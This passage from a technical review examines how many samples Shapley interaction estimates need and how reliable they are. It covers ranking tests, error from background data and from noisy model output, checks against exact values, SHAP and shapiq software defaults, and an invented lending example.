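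The algorithm saves samples by ignoring comparisons that are already clear. In one explanation of an income prediction, the leading feature needed only its first 100 samples. Ordinary Shapley sampling with the same total number of samples ranked features less reliably, and its error rate often exceeded the permitted rate.

Discarding old samples makes each new test independent of the last, but every retest is still another chance for a tied pair to pass. Three independent tests at the 5% level have a 14% chance of at least one false success. The 10,000-sample limit restricts the number of tests. In several experimental settings, the highest error rate for any input was exactly the permitted 10% or 20%.

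SPRT-SHAP uses KernelSHAP, which estimates all features from the same coalitions, so it cannot discard the samples for only two features. It keeps all samples and applies a stricter test, designed for repeated checking, after every 1,000 samples, up to 50,000. The table shows how many of the five data sets it converged on often enough for Goldwasser and Hooker to report an error rate.

| Claim | 90% confidence | 80% confidence |
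|---|---|---|
| Set of the top two | 5 | 5 |
| Order of the top two | 4 | 4 |
| Set of the top five | 5 | 5 |
| Order of the top five | 0 | 1 |

StableSHAP had no such gaps. However, the reported error rates for both algorithms cover only inputs on which the algorithm succeeded in at least 90% of runs, so they describe the easier cases. Finding an exact order takes far more samples than finding a set, and it can fail even with 50,000 samples and at most 30 features.

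### SHAP@k

Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues (2023), in *SHAP@k*, accept an approximate answer to avoid the extra sampling needed to separate near ties. They wanted to find the four features that contributed most to the rejection of a credit application, because US lenders have to give applicants such reasons. With probability 1 − δ, their algorithm returns k features whose Shapley values are all at least the k-th highest true value minus a tolerance ε.

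The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Calculate an interval for every feature, with the failure probability δ divided by the number of features.
2. Find the lowest lower limit among the current top k and the highest upper limit among the others.
3. Stop if the upper limit exceeds the lower one by at most ε. Otherwise, sample these two features again.

Step 3 directs samples to the boundary of the list. On German credit data with 61 features, with ε = 0.005 and δ = 10⁻⁶, sampling until every interval was narrow enough took about 398,000 model evaluations on average. The procedure reduced this to 28,000. With KernelSHAP, which can use the stopping rule but cannot sample two features alone, the average fell from 221,000 to 28,000. Across four data sets and both estimators, the number of evaluations fell by a factor of 1.2 to 14.2.

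The algorithm returns an unordered set. Kariyappa and colleagues suggest running it for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on to get the order, but they did not test this. They also do not correct their intervals for repeated checking, so the stated guarantee does not strictly hold, although a δ of one in a million leaves a wide margin.

### From single inputs to interactions

All of these methods rank single inputs. The Goldwasser and Hooker test depends only on the distribution of the estimates, so it also applies to interactions if each pair has its own random contexts and enough of them for a normal approximation. SHAP@k applies under the same conditions. SHAP-IQ, SVARM-IQ and the regression methods use the same coalitions for every pair, which violates the independence assumption. KernelSHAP has the same problem, and Goldwasser and Hooker found no excess errors with it, but nobody has shown this for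 interactions.

Ranking pairs instead of single players raises the number of candidates from n to n(n − 1)/2, but this matters little by itself. Going from 20 players to 190 pairs raises the multiplier in SHAP@k's confidence intervals from 3.02 to 3.65 at an overall level of 95%. Keeping the intervals the same width then requires 46% more samples per candidate.

Near ties take far more samples to separate. If 20 values are evenly spread between −0.5 and 0.5, neighbours are 0.053 apart. With 190 values, they are 0.0053 apart, and separating two neighbours takes about 99 times as many samples. Real interactions tend to cluster around zero, which makes the lower part of the ranking even harder to resolve. To rank by absolute value, Goldwasser and Hooker flip the sign of negative estimates and still treat them as normally distributed, which works for strong effects but not for weak ones whose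 sign is uncertain.

A list can also have more places than there are real interactions. Game A has three, so random pairs fill two places in a top five, and two runs share only about 60% of their top five even if both find all three real interactions. A better rule is to list only pairs whose sign the run has established, after correcting for the number of candidate pairs, and to present near ties as ties. The tolerance in SHAP@k serves the same purpose.

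A search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no method that directly tests rankings of sampled Shapley interactions. The closest is LENS (Gao and Sun, 2026, *Beyond Interaction Scores*), which was designed for a related question. Gao and Sun train two models on separate data, rank all pairs by interaction strength in the first, and test whether each pair's interaction pattern also appears in the second. They apply a single correction for multiple testing across all n(n − 1)/2 pairs.

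On French motor insurance data, the second model reproduced 78% of the strongest pattern, between vehicle age and brand, but only 3% of the fifth strongest, between vehicle age and region. Coalition sampling does not cause such a failure, because an exact calculation on the first model would still show the interaction. LENS also measures interactions by averaging predictions over a grid of feature values, not with a Shapley index.

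Gao and Sun found that checking only for agreement kept patterns that were reproducible but negligible. Without a minimum size, their test kept an average of 403 of 1,225 pairs for neural networks in data with 50 features and no interactions. Requiring a strength of at least 2% of the spread of the predictions eliminated almost all of them. A ranking of interactions from repeated sampling runs needs a similar minimum, because with enough samples even a trivial interaction has a stable sign.

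The same paper compared rankings on twelve functions with known interactions by measuring the share of true pairs in the top 15. The share was 72% for SHAP-IQ, 56% for a program for the faithful Shapley index, and 88% for LENS's ranking. These figures reflect sampling error, errors in the trained models, and differences between the scores, so they do not measure how reliably SHAP-IQ ranks a given model's interactions.

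*iLOCO* (2025) provides confidence intervals for a different interaction score, based on removing features. It reports no earlier method of quantifying uncertainty specifically for interactions, but SHAP-IQ (2023) had already provided error bounds and variance estimates. Confidence intervals for individual pairs do not guarantee an accurate list of interactions. In Gao and Sun's test with 50 features and three real interactions, one version of iLOCO selected 399 pairs on average, even after a correction for multiple testing.

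### Why the largest estimate is too large

The top-ranked pair often ranks first partly because sampling error exaggerated its interaction. If the true interactions for all 190 pairs of 20 players are zero and the errors are independent, the largest estimate in absolute value is on average about 3 standard errors from zero, or about 0.15 with a standard error of 0.05. For the 20 single players, with the same standard error, the corresponding value is 0.11.

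Estimates of real interactions are exaggerated in the same way. If ten pairs share the highest true value, 0.10, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.05, the largest of the ten estimates averages 0.177. The exaggeration is small only when the leading pair is several standard errors ahead of the rest.

Reporting only interactions whose interval excludes zero also inflates the estimates, even for a single pair. In Game B with 100 contexts, the interval for (i, j) lies above zero in 48% of runs, and the estimates in those runs average 0.144, compared with an exact value of 0.1. With 218 contexts, the interval lies above zero in 80% of runs, and their estimates average 0.112. The sample size needed to establish an interaction's sign is therefore too small to estimate its strength reliably.

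Choosing the pairs from one run and estimating their values from a second, independent run avoids this problem. Errors that helped a pair into the list do not affect the second run's estimates, so an unbiased estimator gives unbiased values for the selected pairs. The second run can need far fewer evaluations because it only has to cover the listed pairs. For five pairs with a spread like Game A's, intervals of ±0.05 take the 7,680 evaluations calculated earlier for separate contexts.

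Resampling only the five listed pairs cannot recover a pair that narrowly missed the list in the first run. Resampling the ten strongest candidates recovers many such pairs, but doubles the size of the second run to 15,360 evaluations. If the second run also determines which five pairs to report, its estimates are again somewhat too large, and unbiased values require a third sample.

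## Finding errors that more coalition samples do not remove

Drawing more coalitions brings an unbiased estimate closer to the exact interaction for one value function. If that function comes from a small background sample or a model with random output, its exact interaction may differ from the intended one. An estimator can also return the same wrong number in every run.

### Error from the background data

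For tabular data, v(S) is usually the model's average output when background examples supply the values of the features outside S. A program that draws 100 background examples at the start and reuses them for every coalition estimates the interactions for those 100 examples. If they represent a larger data set, the interactions for the full data set will differ, and sampling more coalitions cannot correct the difference. This error does not arise when the 100 examples are themselves the intended comparison.

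Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, varied the number of background examples for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which bases each prediction on the most similar training examples. They trained it on Folktables Travel, a prediction task built from US census data. They evaluated every coalition rather than a sample, and estimated each coalition's value from 500, 5,000 or all 133,549 training examples. They then calculated n-Shapley values with n equal to the number of features, which makes each group's value its difference ΔK in the empty context.

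With 500 background examples, the explanation contained spurious interactions, including some of orders 4 and 5, and parts of them vanished with 5,000. The plots for 5,000 and 133,549 examples looked almost the same. Main effects were already precise with 500 examples, but many small higher-order effects were still imprecise with 5,000. The plots don't show this imprecision because they display sums of many effects, which are more precise than the individual effects. A background sample that is large enough for main effects can therefore be too small for interactions.

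### An interval that covers both sources of error

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, derive a confidence interval that accounts for both coalition sampling and background sampling. They start from simpler games, in each of which a single background example supplies all absent entries. The Shapley values for the whole background distribution are the averages of the Shapley values in these games.

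Merrick and Taly tested the interval only on Shapley values, but the derivation carries over to interactions because an interaction index is also a weighted sum of coalition values. For a pair, the procedure is:

1. Draw one background example at random.
2. Draw a context independently of that example.
3. Calculate the second difference, using the same example for all four evaluations.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 N times and report the mean ± 1.96 · (standard deviation of the N results) / √N.

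Step 2 can use several contexts or a different estimator, as long as the estimator is unbiased. KernelSHAP and tree surrogates don't strictly qualify, because the interval doesn't account for their bias.

Using the same example for all four evaluations removes noise. If the model is additive, the second difference is then exactly zero for every example, whereas it would be zero only on average if each evaluation used a different example.

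The formula also shows how to divide the evaluations between examples and contexts. Let β² be the variance of the exact interaction from one background example to another, and τ² the average variance of the second differences within a single-example game. With b examples and m separate contexts for each,

variance = β²/b + τ²/(b · m)

Suppose β² is 0.04 and τ² is 0.25. With 100 examples and 100 contexts for each, the standard error is 0.0206. Using ten times as many contexts per example reduces it only to 0.0201, because the first term doesn't change. Using 10,000 examples with one context each reduces it to 0.0054, with no more model calls than the original design. Drawing a new example for every context is therefore better than reusing a small background sample.

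In Merrick and Taly's experiment, a model with five features predicted 210 bicycle rentals for one hour. The table shows 95% intervals for the Shapley values of two features.

| Feature | 100 background examples | Full test set |
|---|---|---|
| Hour of the day | −36 to 15 | 0.0 to 5.1 |
| Working day | −1 to 12 | 0.6 to 2.0 |

With 100 examples, neither interval establishes whether the value is positive or negative. (The paper estimates 8 for the working day, but the centre of the interval from −1 to 12 is 5.5.) Five features have only 32 coalitions, so evaluating them all would be easy, but the uncertainty from the background sample would remain. Merrick and Taly mention that the official KernelSHAP program displays a warning for more than 100 background examples. That warning may discourage users from choosing a large enough sample.

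Even a precisely estimated average can also be small because large effects cancel. The hour had a mean Shapley value of only 3, but it had the largest absolute value of the five features in more than 60% of the single-example games. A pair's interactions can cancel across background examples in the same way, so their standard deviation is worth reporting alongside the mean.

### Which source dominates

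Jia and Pei (2026), in *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data*, varied data sampling and permutation sampling separately. Their players are ten data providers, and v(S) measures the accuracy of a predictor built from the data of the providers in S. Each provider contributes a random sample of its data, and each new set of samples defines a new game. They estimated Shapley values, not interactions, but the variance formula above still applies if games replace background examples and permutations replace contexts.

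With 100 permutations per game, increasing the number of games from 10 to 200 reduced the variance of the estimated mean by 94.9% on synthetic data and 93.9% on wine-quality data. Jia and Pei concluded that data sampling was the dominant source of variance. However, each additional game adds another 100 permutations, so twenty times as many games should reduce the variance by 95% whichever source dominates.

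Comparing runs with the same total number of permutations is more informative. The variances in the table are in millionths.

| Games | Permutations per game | Total permutations | Synthetic data | Wine data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 91.6 | 100 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 11.2 | 62.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 7.7 | 11.0 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1.06 | 6.74 |

Spreading 10,000 permutations over 100 games instead of 10 reduces the variance by a factor of 5.7 on the wine data but only 1.5 on the synthetic data. By the formula fitted to the last two rows, data sampling accounts for about 57% of the variance on the wine data and about 4% on the synthetic data when each game has 100 permutations. Jia and Pei's conclusion therefore holds for the wine data but not for the synthetic data. The larger source of variance depends on the problem, so it has to be measured for each new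 model and data set.

Jia and Pei's second method draws one pool of records per provider and creates new games by resampling from the pools. The method has the same limitation as a fixed background sample. On the wine data, with 1,000 permutations per game, increasing the number of games from 50 to 200 reduced the variance from 13.7 to 3.64 millionths when every game used fresh data. With pooled data, the variance was 20.2 millionths with 50 games and 20.9 millionths with 200. The pooled figures come from only five repetitions, but they fit Jia and Pei's proof that resampling cannot remove the differences between pools.

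### Random model output

If a language model writes an answer by random sampling, evaluating the same coalition twice can give different scores. Suppose each evaluation has independent noise with mean 0 and variance t. A difference of order s adds and subtracts 2^s evaluations. A minus sign does not change a variance, so the noise in the difference has variance

t + t + … + t = 2^s · t

The noise variance is 4t for a pair, 8t for a triple and 16t for a group of four, where t is the noise variance of a single evaluation. The standard deviation of the noise is therefore twice that of a single evaluation for a pair and four times for a group of four.

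The same rule helps explain the spurious effects in the Folktables experiment, because averaging over too few background examples also adds noise to each evaluation. Each value in that experiment was a single difference in the empty context, so there was no averaging over contexts to reduce the noise.

If the noise in the evaluations that make up a difference has a common correlation c, the variance falls to 2^s · t · (1 − c). Using the same random seed for all the evaluations may reduce the variance, but only if the seed affects the prompts similarly.

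**Fresh noise.** If the program calls the model again for every evaluation, the noise averages out along with the coalition sampling error. For a pair with m separate contexts,

sampling variance = (τ² + 4t) / m

Suppose the model's output in Game A were a random success or failure, with a variance τ² of about 0.25 per evaluation. The numerator would then be 1.25 instead of 0.25, and keeping the error to at most 0.05 with 95% confidence would take about 1,921 contexts instead of 384. For a fixed number of evaluations, drawing new contexts is better than repeating evaluations in the old ones because a new context reduces both terms.

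**Cached noise.** Many programs store a coalition's first value and reuse it whenever the coalition comes up again. The stored noise then becomes part of the value function. As the run samples more coalitions, the estimate converges to the interaction in this noisy table. Even a full enumeration leaves an error with variance

4t / (n − 1)² · Σ 1/C(n − 2, ℓ)

where ℓ runs over the context sizes from 0 to n − 2. With 14 players this is 0.052t, a standard deviation of 0.23√t. For a group of four, the same calculation gives 0.55√t. If t is 0.25, the pair's error has a standard deviation of 0.11, which is large compared with many real interactions.

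About 90% of the pair's error variance comes from eight evaluations, four in the empty context and four in the context of all other players. These two contexts have by far the largest weights. For all pairs among 14 players, the evaluations in these contexts cover the 212 coalitions of sizes 0, 1, 2, 12, 13 and 14. Evaluating each coalition ten times and storing the average takes 1,908 extra evaluations and reduces the standard deviation from 0.11 to 0.04.

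Repeated runs reveal noise in cached values only if each run starts with an empty cache. If all runs use the same stored values, they have the same error and can produce interaction estimates that are close to each other but wrong.

### Language models at temperature zero

Setting a language model's temperature to 0 makes it choose the most probable word at each step, which should make its output deterministic. Zhu and Zhang (2026) tested whether this holds when the model runs on a shared server in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*. They had models judge candidate solutions to arithmetic problems and compared the resulting rankings, but did not measure interactions.

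One test repeated 100 identical requests after at least 24 hours. The model returned the same full ranking of ten candidates in 78 cases, below the preset standard of 99. The wait did not explain the changes in ranking, because median agreement in a follow-up was 80.5% within a day and 80.0% between days. Four providers showed similar instability. Self-hosting a model with software designed to give repeatable results helped when the server was lightly loaded, but heavy load made disagreements 8.4 times as frequent.

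In another test, a model gave each of four candidates a probability of being correct. Repeating the measurement typically changed a probability by less than 0.01, but the median rank correlation between the original and repeated rankings was 0.40, below the required 0.90. Zhu and Zhang then simulated averaging 8 to 500 random yes-or-no judgments per measurement. The median rank correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.57, but none of the 500 simulations at any sample size passed the test.

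Fresh noise did average out in the simulation, where the standard error of a judgment near 50% fell from 0.157 to 0.022, as expected. The test failed because many candidates were practically tied. The median smallest gap between neighbouring candidates was 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, and 12 of the 32 groups contained exact ties. The formula for separating two estimates gives about 4 × 10¹⁹ yes-or-no samples per candidate for a gap of that size. The simulation is therefore relevant to ranking nearly equal interactions, but it does not show a limit on how precisely one can estimate an interaction's value.

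The repeated requests matter more for interaction estimates, because they show that temperature 0 does not guarantee a deterministic value function. An easy way to measure the noise variance t is to evaluate a few coalitions 20 times each without a cache. The coalitions should include the empty one, the full one, and some of medium size, in case the noise depends on how much of the input is present.

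### Runs that agree on a wrong answer

Like a fixed random seed or a shared background sample, a deterministic choice of coalitions can make runs agree without making them accurate.

Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping Up SHAP*, developed such a method, ST-SHAP, for KernelSHAP. They group coalitions into layers. Layer 1 contains every coalition with exactly one feature present or exactly one absent, layer 2 those with exactly two, and so on. The standard program evaluates the first layers completely and then samples at random from the others. ST-SHAP completes one layer after another and uses any remaining evaluations on the next layer only.

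With 15 features and a budget of 1,200, the standard program evaluates all 240 coalitions in layers 1 and 2 and draws 960 at random from layers 3 to 7. ST-SHAP evaluates all 1,150 coalitions in layers 1 to 3 and draws only 50 at random, from layer 4. With a budget of exactly 30, 240 or 1,150, ST-SHAP makes no random choices.

Kelodjou and colleagues repeated explanations 20 times for ten inputs from each of eight data sets and compared the four features selected in each run. When the budget completed a layer, all runs of ST-SHAP on the same input selected the same features. For one input, the features selected by the standard program with a budget of 200 had a Jaccard index of 0.74 across runs.

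They also compared scores from layer 1 alone with exact Shapley values on five data sets, using R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a result no better than giving every feature the same score. The match was good for most combinations of data and model, with a mean R² of at least 0.98 for all three models of Boston house prices. But the mean was −0.07 for a support vector machine that classified dry beans, and 0.02 for a random forest on credit card data, where the comparison used only ten inputs. In both cases the scores were perfectly repeatable, but their sizes were often badly wrong.

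Game A with 20 players shows how this happens. Layer 1 measures what each feature adds to the empty coalition and what the full coalition loses without it. ST-SHAP averages the two numbers, then shifts all scores equally so that they add up to the correct total. For players i, j and k, the two numbers are 0 and 1, so their average is 0.5. The three averages sum to 1.5 instead of 1, so the shift is −0.5/20. Each active player gets 0.475 instead of 1/3, and each inactive player gets −0.025 instead of 0. Checking that the scores add up to the model's output would not reveal the error.

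Kelodjou and colleagues did not extend the method to interactions. A simple equivalent for a pair would average its second differences with no other players present and with all other players present. This gives the exact answer in both Game A and Game B. But if the value is 1 only when four particular players are all present, and 0 otherwise, it gives 0.5 for each pair among them instead of 1/3. Tests on functions with interactions among at most three players would therefore not reveal this error.

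### Three checks

**Vary one source at a time.** The first check uses four sets of runs, each with a different source of randomness:

| Redraw in every run | Keep fixed | What the spread measures |
|---|---|---|
| Coalitions | Background examples and stored outputs | Coalition sampling |
| Background examples | Coalitions | Background error |
| Model outputs, with an empty cache | Coalitions and background examples | Output noise |
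| Everything | Nothing | Total sampling variance |

If the model's output is random, the second set of runs should average enough repeated evaluations to make the output noise small, because otherwise the set's spread also includes that noise. Ten runs in each set are enough to find a dominant source of error, but not to rank two sources of similar size. If the background is the largest source, the next evaluations should use new background examples, and if output noise is the largest, they should go to fresh or repeated model calls.

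The second set often needs no additional model calls. A program that averages over background examples already calculates the output for each one, so it can store these outputs instead of only their average. Estimating the interaction separately for each of the b examples, with the same coalitions, gives b estimates. Their standard deviation divided by √b is the background standard error, if the examples are independent random draws.

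Comparing estimates with exact interactions on a smaller problem reveals bias in the estimator, such as the bias of a surrogate model, which redrawing everything does not reveal. The number of players can be reduced until it is feasible to enumerate every coalition. For instance, a 60-word text can be grouped into 14 phrases, which gives 16,384 coalitions, with the same model and masking method. The comparison shows the estimator's bias as long as both calculations use the same value function. Repeating the exact calculation with a larger background sample then shows the background error.

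With ten runs, the 95% interval for the bias of one pair extends 0.7 single-run standard deviations in each direction, so a smaller bias can go unnoticed. About 5% of unbiased pairs will also fall outside their intervals by chance. For a deterministic estimator, any difference beyond rounding is bias. Good agreement on 14 phrases is encouraging but does not prove that the estimator works on 60 words, where more complex interactions are possible.

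One test uses a function with known interactions, such as Bordt and von Luxburg's checkerboard. The checkerboard divides each feature's range, from 0 to 1, into λ equal intervals numbered from 0. It adds the interval numbers of k chosen features and returns 0 if the sum is even and 1 if it is odd. The background examples are uniformly distributed.

Bordt and von Luxburg require only that λ is greater than 2, but λ should also be an even whole number if the test is to have simple answers. An absent feature is then equally likely to make the sum even or odd, so v(S) is exactly 1/2 unless all k features are present. With λ = 3, two of the three intervals have even numbers, so the correct answers include lower-order effects.

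For an input whose output is 1, the exact Shapley interaction of any s of the k features is

0.5 / (k − s + 1)

For an output of 0 the sign is negative, and any group that includes another feature has an interaction of 0. (The paper gives the effect of all k features together as the function's value, 0 or 1. Subtracting the average output of 1/2 gives the correct effect, −0.5 or 0.5.)

Testing both k = 3 and k = 4 is worthwhile. With k = 3, every pair among the three features should have an interaction of 0.25 or −0.25. If all coalitions share the same 100 background examples, the background standard error is 0.066, more than a quarter of the exact value, even when every coalition is evaluated. With k = 4, the correct pair interaction is 0.167 or −0.167, but the deterministic average of two contexts would return 0.25 or −0.25.

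Bordt and von Luxburg tested the checkerboard function with 100 to 1,000,000 background samples and five random data sets. With three features, the spurious lower-order effects disappeared given enough samples. With seven features, the interaction was clearly detectable, but estimating it precisely would have required impractically many samples.

The rule for noise growth predicts this result. The output varies between 0 and 1 with variance 1/4, and averaging over b examples reduces the variance to t = 1/(4b). A spurious effect of order s therefore has variance 2^s/(4b). The expected absolute sizes of all spurious effects among the chosen features sum to about 4.1/√b for three features and 186/√b for seven. With a million examples, these totals are 0.004 and 0.19, compared with a real effect of 0.5.

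## Deciding whether an explanation is reliable enough to report

Few explanations need every check described so far. The claim being reported determines which checks matter and how many samples they need, so analysts should settle the claim before drawing most of the samples.

### The decision in seven steps

1. Compare the cost of evaluating all 2^n coalitions with the cost of sampling. If enumeration is affordable, enumerate and go to step 6.
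2. Write down the claim for each pair: a value within a tolerance, a sign, a rank or the absence of an interaction. Set the maximum budget at the same time.
3. Run a pilot, for example 100 contexts per pair, and measure the spread of the second differences.
4. Choose an estimator and calculate the budget from that spread. If the budget exceeds the maximum, plan for a weaker claim.
5. Make ten independent runs and calculate an interval for each interaction.
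6. Redraw the background examples, and also the model's outputs if they are random. Widen the intervals if this adds to the spread.
7. Report each claim that meets its criterion. Otherwise, make the strongest claim that the interval still supports, or withhold the result.

Tree models rarely require the steps after step 1. SHAP, the most widely known Shapley package, and shapiq, the package by Muschalik and colleagues, both calculate pair interactions for these models exactly, without enumeration. Step 6 still applies when the exact calculation uses a sample of background examples.

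For an estimator that averages contexts, step 5 requires no extra samples, because the ten runs can split the calculated budget. A regression or a surrogate model needs the full budget in every run, plus a comparison with exact values on a smaller problem to detect bias.

Weakening a claim in step 7 is valid even after the analyst has seen the result. If an interval contains the exact value, every statement that follows from the interval is true, so one interval can support a value, a sign and an upper limit without additional risk of error. But sampling further after a failed check gives the estimate another chance to pass, so it requires the larger multipliers for repeated checks.

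### A criterion for each kind of claim

The criteria in the table apply to one claim chosen in advance. "Interval" means a 95% interval from an unbiased estimator whose standard error includes the background error.

| Claim | Criterion | Error it permits |
|---|---|---|
| The value, to within ε | The interval extends at most ε to either side | The interval misses the exact value in 5% of runs |
| The interaction is positive | The whole interval is above zero | At most 2.5% of runs lead to this claim if the exact value is zero or negative |
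| One interaction is larger than another | The whole interval for their difference is above zero | At most 2.5% of runs lead to this claim if the first is not larger |
| The interaction is negligible | The whole interval is inside a range fixed beforehand | At most 2.5% of runs lead to this claim if the exact value is outside the range |

With several pairs, dividing the permitted 5% chance of error equally among them keeps the overall chance at or below 5%. For five pairs, this means using 99% intervals, which extend 2.58 standard errors to either side instead of 1.96. If the standard error is estimated only from the spread of ten runs, Student's t-distribution raises the multiplier for a 95% interval from 1.96 to 2.26.

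Reporting a list of the strongest pairs requires a test of the whole list. Goldwasser and Hooker developed such a test for single features. The user has to fix the list's length beforehand if the claim is only about which features belong on it. If the claim is about their order, the test determines how many ranks it can verify. The user can also test every rank separately and mark the significant ones, as statistical software does with regression coefficients. Goldwasser and Hooker consider this a useful summary but warn that, with so many tests, not every marked rank holds at the stated confidence level.

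### Showing that an interaction is negligible

An interaction can be nonzero even when its interval includes zero. In Game B, the exact interaction is 0.1, yet with 100 contexts the 95% interval includes zero in about half of all runs. With fewer contexts, the interval would be wider and would include zero more often.

Claiming that an interaction is absent therefore requires a negligible range from −d to d, where d is the smallest interaction that would matter to a reader. Checking whether the 95% confidence interval lies inside this range is called an equivalence test. If the exact interaction is d, the interval can lie inside the range only if the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors too low, which happens in 2.5% of runs.

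The test also has to succeed when the interaction really is zero. For an 80% chance of success, d must be at least 1.96 + 1.28 = 3.24 standard errors, which gives

m ≥ 10.5 · τ² / d²

where τ² is again the variance of the second differences. If the exact interaction is d/2, the required number of contexts triples to 31.4 · τ²/d². Showing that an interaction is negligible thus takes more samples than establishing the sign of an interaction of size d, which needs 7.85 · τ²/d².

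The analyst has to choose the range before the main run, because any interaction would count as negligible if the range were wide enough. The range also applies to each pair separately, so negligible interactions could still have a large total. Among 190 pairs, interactions of 0.02 each could add up to 3.8.

Missing rare contexts makes both the estimate and its standard error too small. A sample of m contexts has at least a 95% chance of including any given type of context whose probability is 3/m or more. If the output is a probability, no second difference exceeds 2 in absolute value, so a type that the sample missed probably contributes no more than 6/m to the interaction. This allowance is 0.06 for 100 contexts and 0.007 for 900. Extending the interval by this amount at both ends is a sensible precaution.

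A biased estimator can pass the test for the wrong reason. For example, a surrogate built from trees of depth 2 would pass it for every triple.

### Conventions and software defaults

The two common thresholds are an instability ratio below 0.1 and a coefficient of variation below 10%. Both come from papers that used curves of repeated estimates to choose how many samples to take. Zhang and colleagues applied the first threshold to the average interaction strength in an image, and Oh applied the second to a score that does not average over contexts. Neither curve shows how often a claim about a single pair would be wrong.

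For a single strong interaction, the threshold ratio of 0.1 corresponds to a 95% interval of about ±17%, and the threshold coefficient of 10% to about ±20%. This is reasonable precision for estimating the interaction's value, but far more than is needed to determine its sign. Neither threshold can confirm that an interaction is negligible, because both measures are high when the exact value is close to zero.

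SHAP's defaults are for the Shapley values of single players. In version 0.52.0, which SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) date to 28 May 2026, KernelSHAP uses 2n + 2,048 samples by default for n players. (The package has since reached version 0.54.1.) This is enough to cover every coalition for up to 11 players, but it grows by only two per additional player, to 2,088 for 20 players and 2,248 for 100. The documentation says that more samples reduce the variance but gives no error for the default. Seldon's *KernelSHAP* page, for another implementation, lists the same formula and encourages users to experiment to balance accuracy and runtime.

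The formula 2n + 2,048 would be a poor guide to the number of samples needed for interactions. For a regression on all pairs, it gives fewer than the recommended five evaluations per coefficient with 29 or more players, and fewer evaluations than coefficients with 66 or more.

Since version 0.47.0, SHAP's KernelSHAP program has by default selected ten features and left the others out of the fit, so their reported values are zero. With 20 players, ten of the zeros can come from this setting and are not evidence that those players have no effect.

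SHAP's permutation explainer uses ten permutations by default, each in forward and reverse order, which takes 420 evaluations for 20 players. This default suits models with no interactions beyond pairs, because a single forward and reverse pass gives their exact Shapley values. SHAP provides error bounds only if the user requests them.

A short example in the SHAP package description uses only 100 samples. It explains the iris data, which has four features and so only 16 coalitions.

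The shapiq documentation (from before version 1.7.0) lists no default budget for interactions, so the user has to supply one. The default order is 1, which gives Shapley values and no interactions. In the description of version 1.8.0, released on 20 October 2026, Muschalik and colleagues use 256 evaluations for eight features. Their sample output correctly marks the result as not estimated, because eight features have exactly 256 coalitions. With 20 features, the same budget would barely exceed the minimum for a regression on pairs.

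Some R packages use a measured error to decide when to stop sampling instead. *permshap* calculates exact Shapley values for up to eight features. For more features, it samples until the values are precise enough, with a default tolerance of 0.01, and returns standard errors. xplainfi's *MarginalSAGE* (2026), which estimates feature importance over a whole data set, has a similar rule with a standard-error threshold of 0.01. This rule is off by default, in which case the program uses ten permutations. Both rules calculate errors only for single features.

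The shapiq program for replacing absent features draws 100 background rows by default, and *permshap* uses 200. Neither number guarantees a particular precision, because precision depends on how much the interaction varies between background examples. Version 1.8.0 of shapiq warns users of tabular data that it uses only a subsample. Passing the sample size explicitly removes this warning but doesn't remove the error from sampling the background.

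When repeating a run, the user should check what a new seed changes. In shapiq, setting the explainer's random state also resets the random states of the estimator and the program that replaces absent features. A new seed can therefore change both the coalitions and the background rows. Changing both is useful for measuring the total variance, but separating the two sources requires controlling them individually.

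### A worked case with five pairs

All the data in this example are invented. A model uses 20 features to predict the probability that a borrower will default. A lender wants to explain one prediction and has chosen five pairs of features in advance. The background data consist of 10,000 past applicants.

One model call takes 0.1 seconds. Evaluating all 1,048,576 coalitions would take 29 hours for a single background example and 121 days for 100 examples. The lender therefore decides to sample coalitions, using at most 40,000 calls (67 minutes).

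The lender wants values to within ±0.02, or two percentage points of default probability. If that takes too many samples, knowing the sign of an interaction with a magnitude of at least 0.05 would be enough. Values between −0.02 and 0.02 count as negligible. Each of the five intervals has a confidence level of 99%, so there is at least a 95% chance that all five contain their true values.

Separate contexts suit a handful of chosen pairs. Each context comes with its own random background example, which supplies the absent features in all four evaluations. The pilot takes 5 · 100 · 4 = 2,000 calls. With s for the measured standard deviation of the second differences, the required numbers of contexts are

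value to within ±0.02: 6.63 · s² / 0.02²

sign of an interaction of 0.05: 11.7 · s² / 0.05²

negligible, if the interaction is zero: 14.9 · s² / 0.02²

The last two formulas give an 80% chance of success. They have larger constants than the single-pair formulas because they use 99% intervals.

| Pair | Pilot estimate | s | Contexts for value | Contexts for sign | Contexts for negligible | Planned claim | Contexts planned |
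|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt | 0.18 | 0.30 | 1,493 | 421 | 3,348 | value | 1,600 |
| Loan amount, term | −0.12 | 0.40 | 2,654 | 748 | 5,952 | value | 2,800 |
| Age, years in job | 0.07 | 0.60 | 5,972 | 1,682 | 13,392 | sign | 1,800 |
| Savings, housing | 0.004 | 0.12 | 239 | 68 | 536 | negligible | 900 |
| Earlier loans, late payments | 0.03 | 0.70 | 8,128 | 2,290 | 18,228 | sign | 2,400 |

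Estimating all five values would take about 74,000 calls, almost twice the maximum. The lender therefore estimates only the sign for the two pairs with the largest spread. For four of the pairs, it adds about 5% to 7% to the calculated number of contexts because the pilot's spread is uncertain. It adds more for the savings and housing pair to protect against rare contexts. The total is 9,500 contexts, or 38,000 calls, which together with the pilot uses the whole budget.

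The lender divides these contexts among ten runs, each with a different seed, new background examples and an empty cache. The final estimate for each pair is the average second difference across the contexts from all ten runs, excluding the pilot. The lender calculates its standard error from the spread of those second differences.

The ten runs provide a check on that standard error. For income and debt, it is 0.0078, so estimates from single runs, each with a tenth of the contexts, should have a standard deviation of about 0.025. The measured standard deviation is 0.027, and the difference is well within the uncertainty expected from only ten runs. A much larger value would have suggested an error in the program or random choices shared by the contexts within a run.

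The second-to-last column in the final table shows the instability ratio to expect if the lender repeated the entire calculation, assuming that each exact interaction equals its estimate.

| Pair | Estimate | Interval | Instability ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt | 0.164 | 0.144 to 0.184 | 0.05 | report the value |
| Loan amount, term | −0.093 | −0.112 to −0.074 | 0.09 | report the value |
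| Age, years in job | 0.058 | 0.021 to 0.095 | 0.28 | report as positive |
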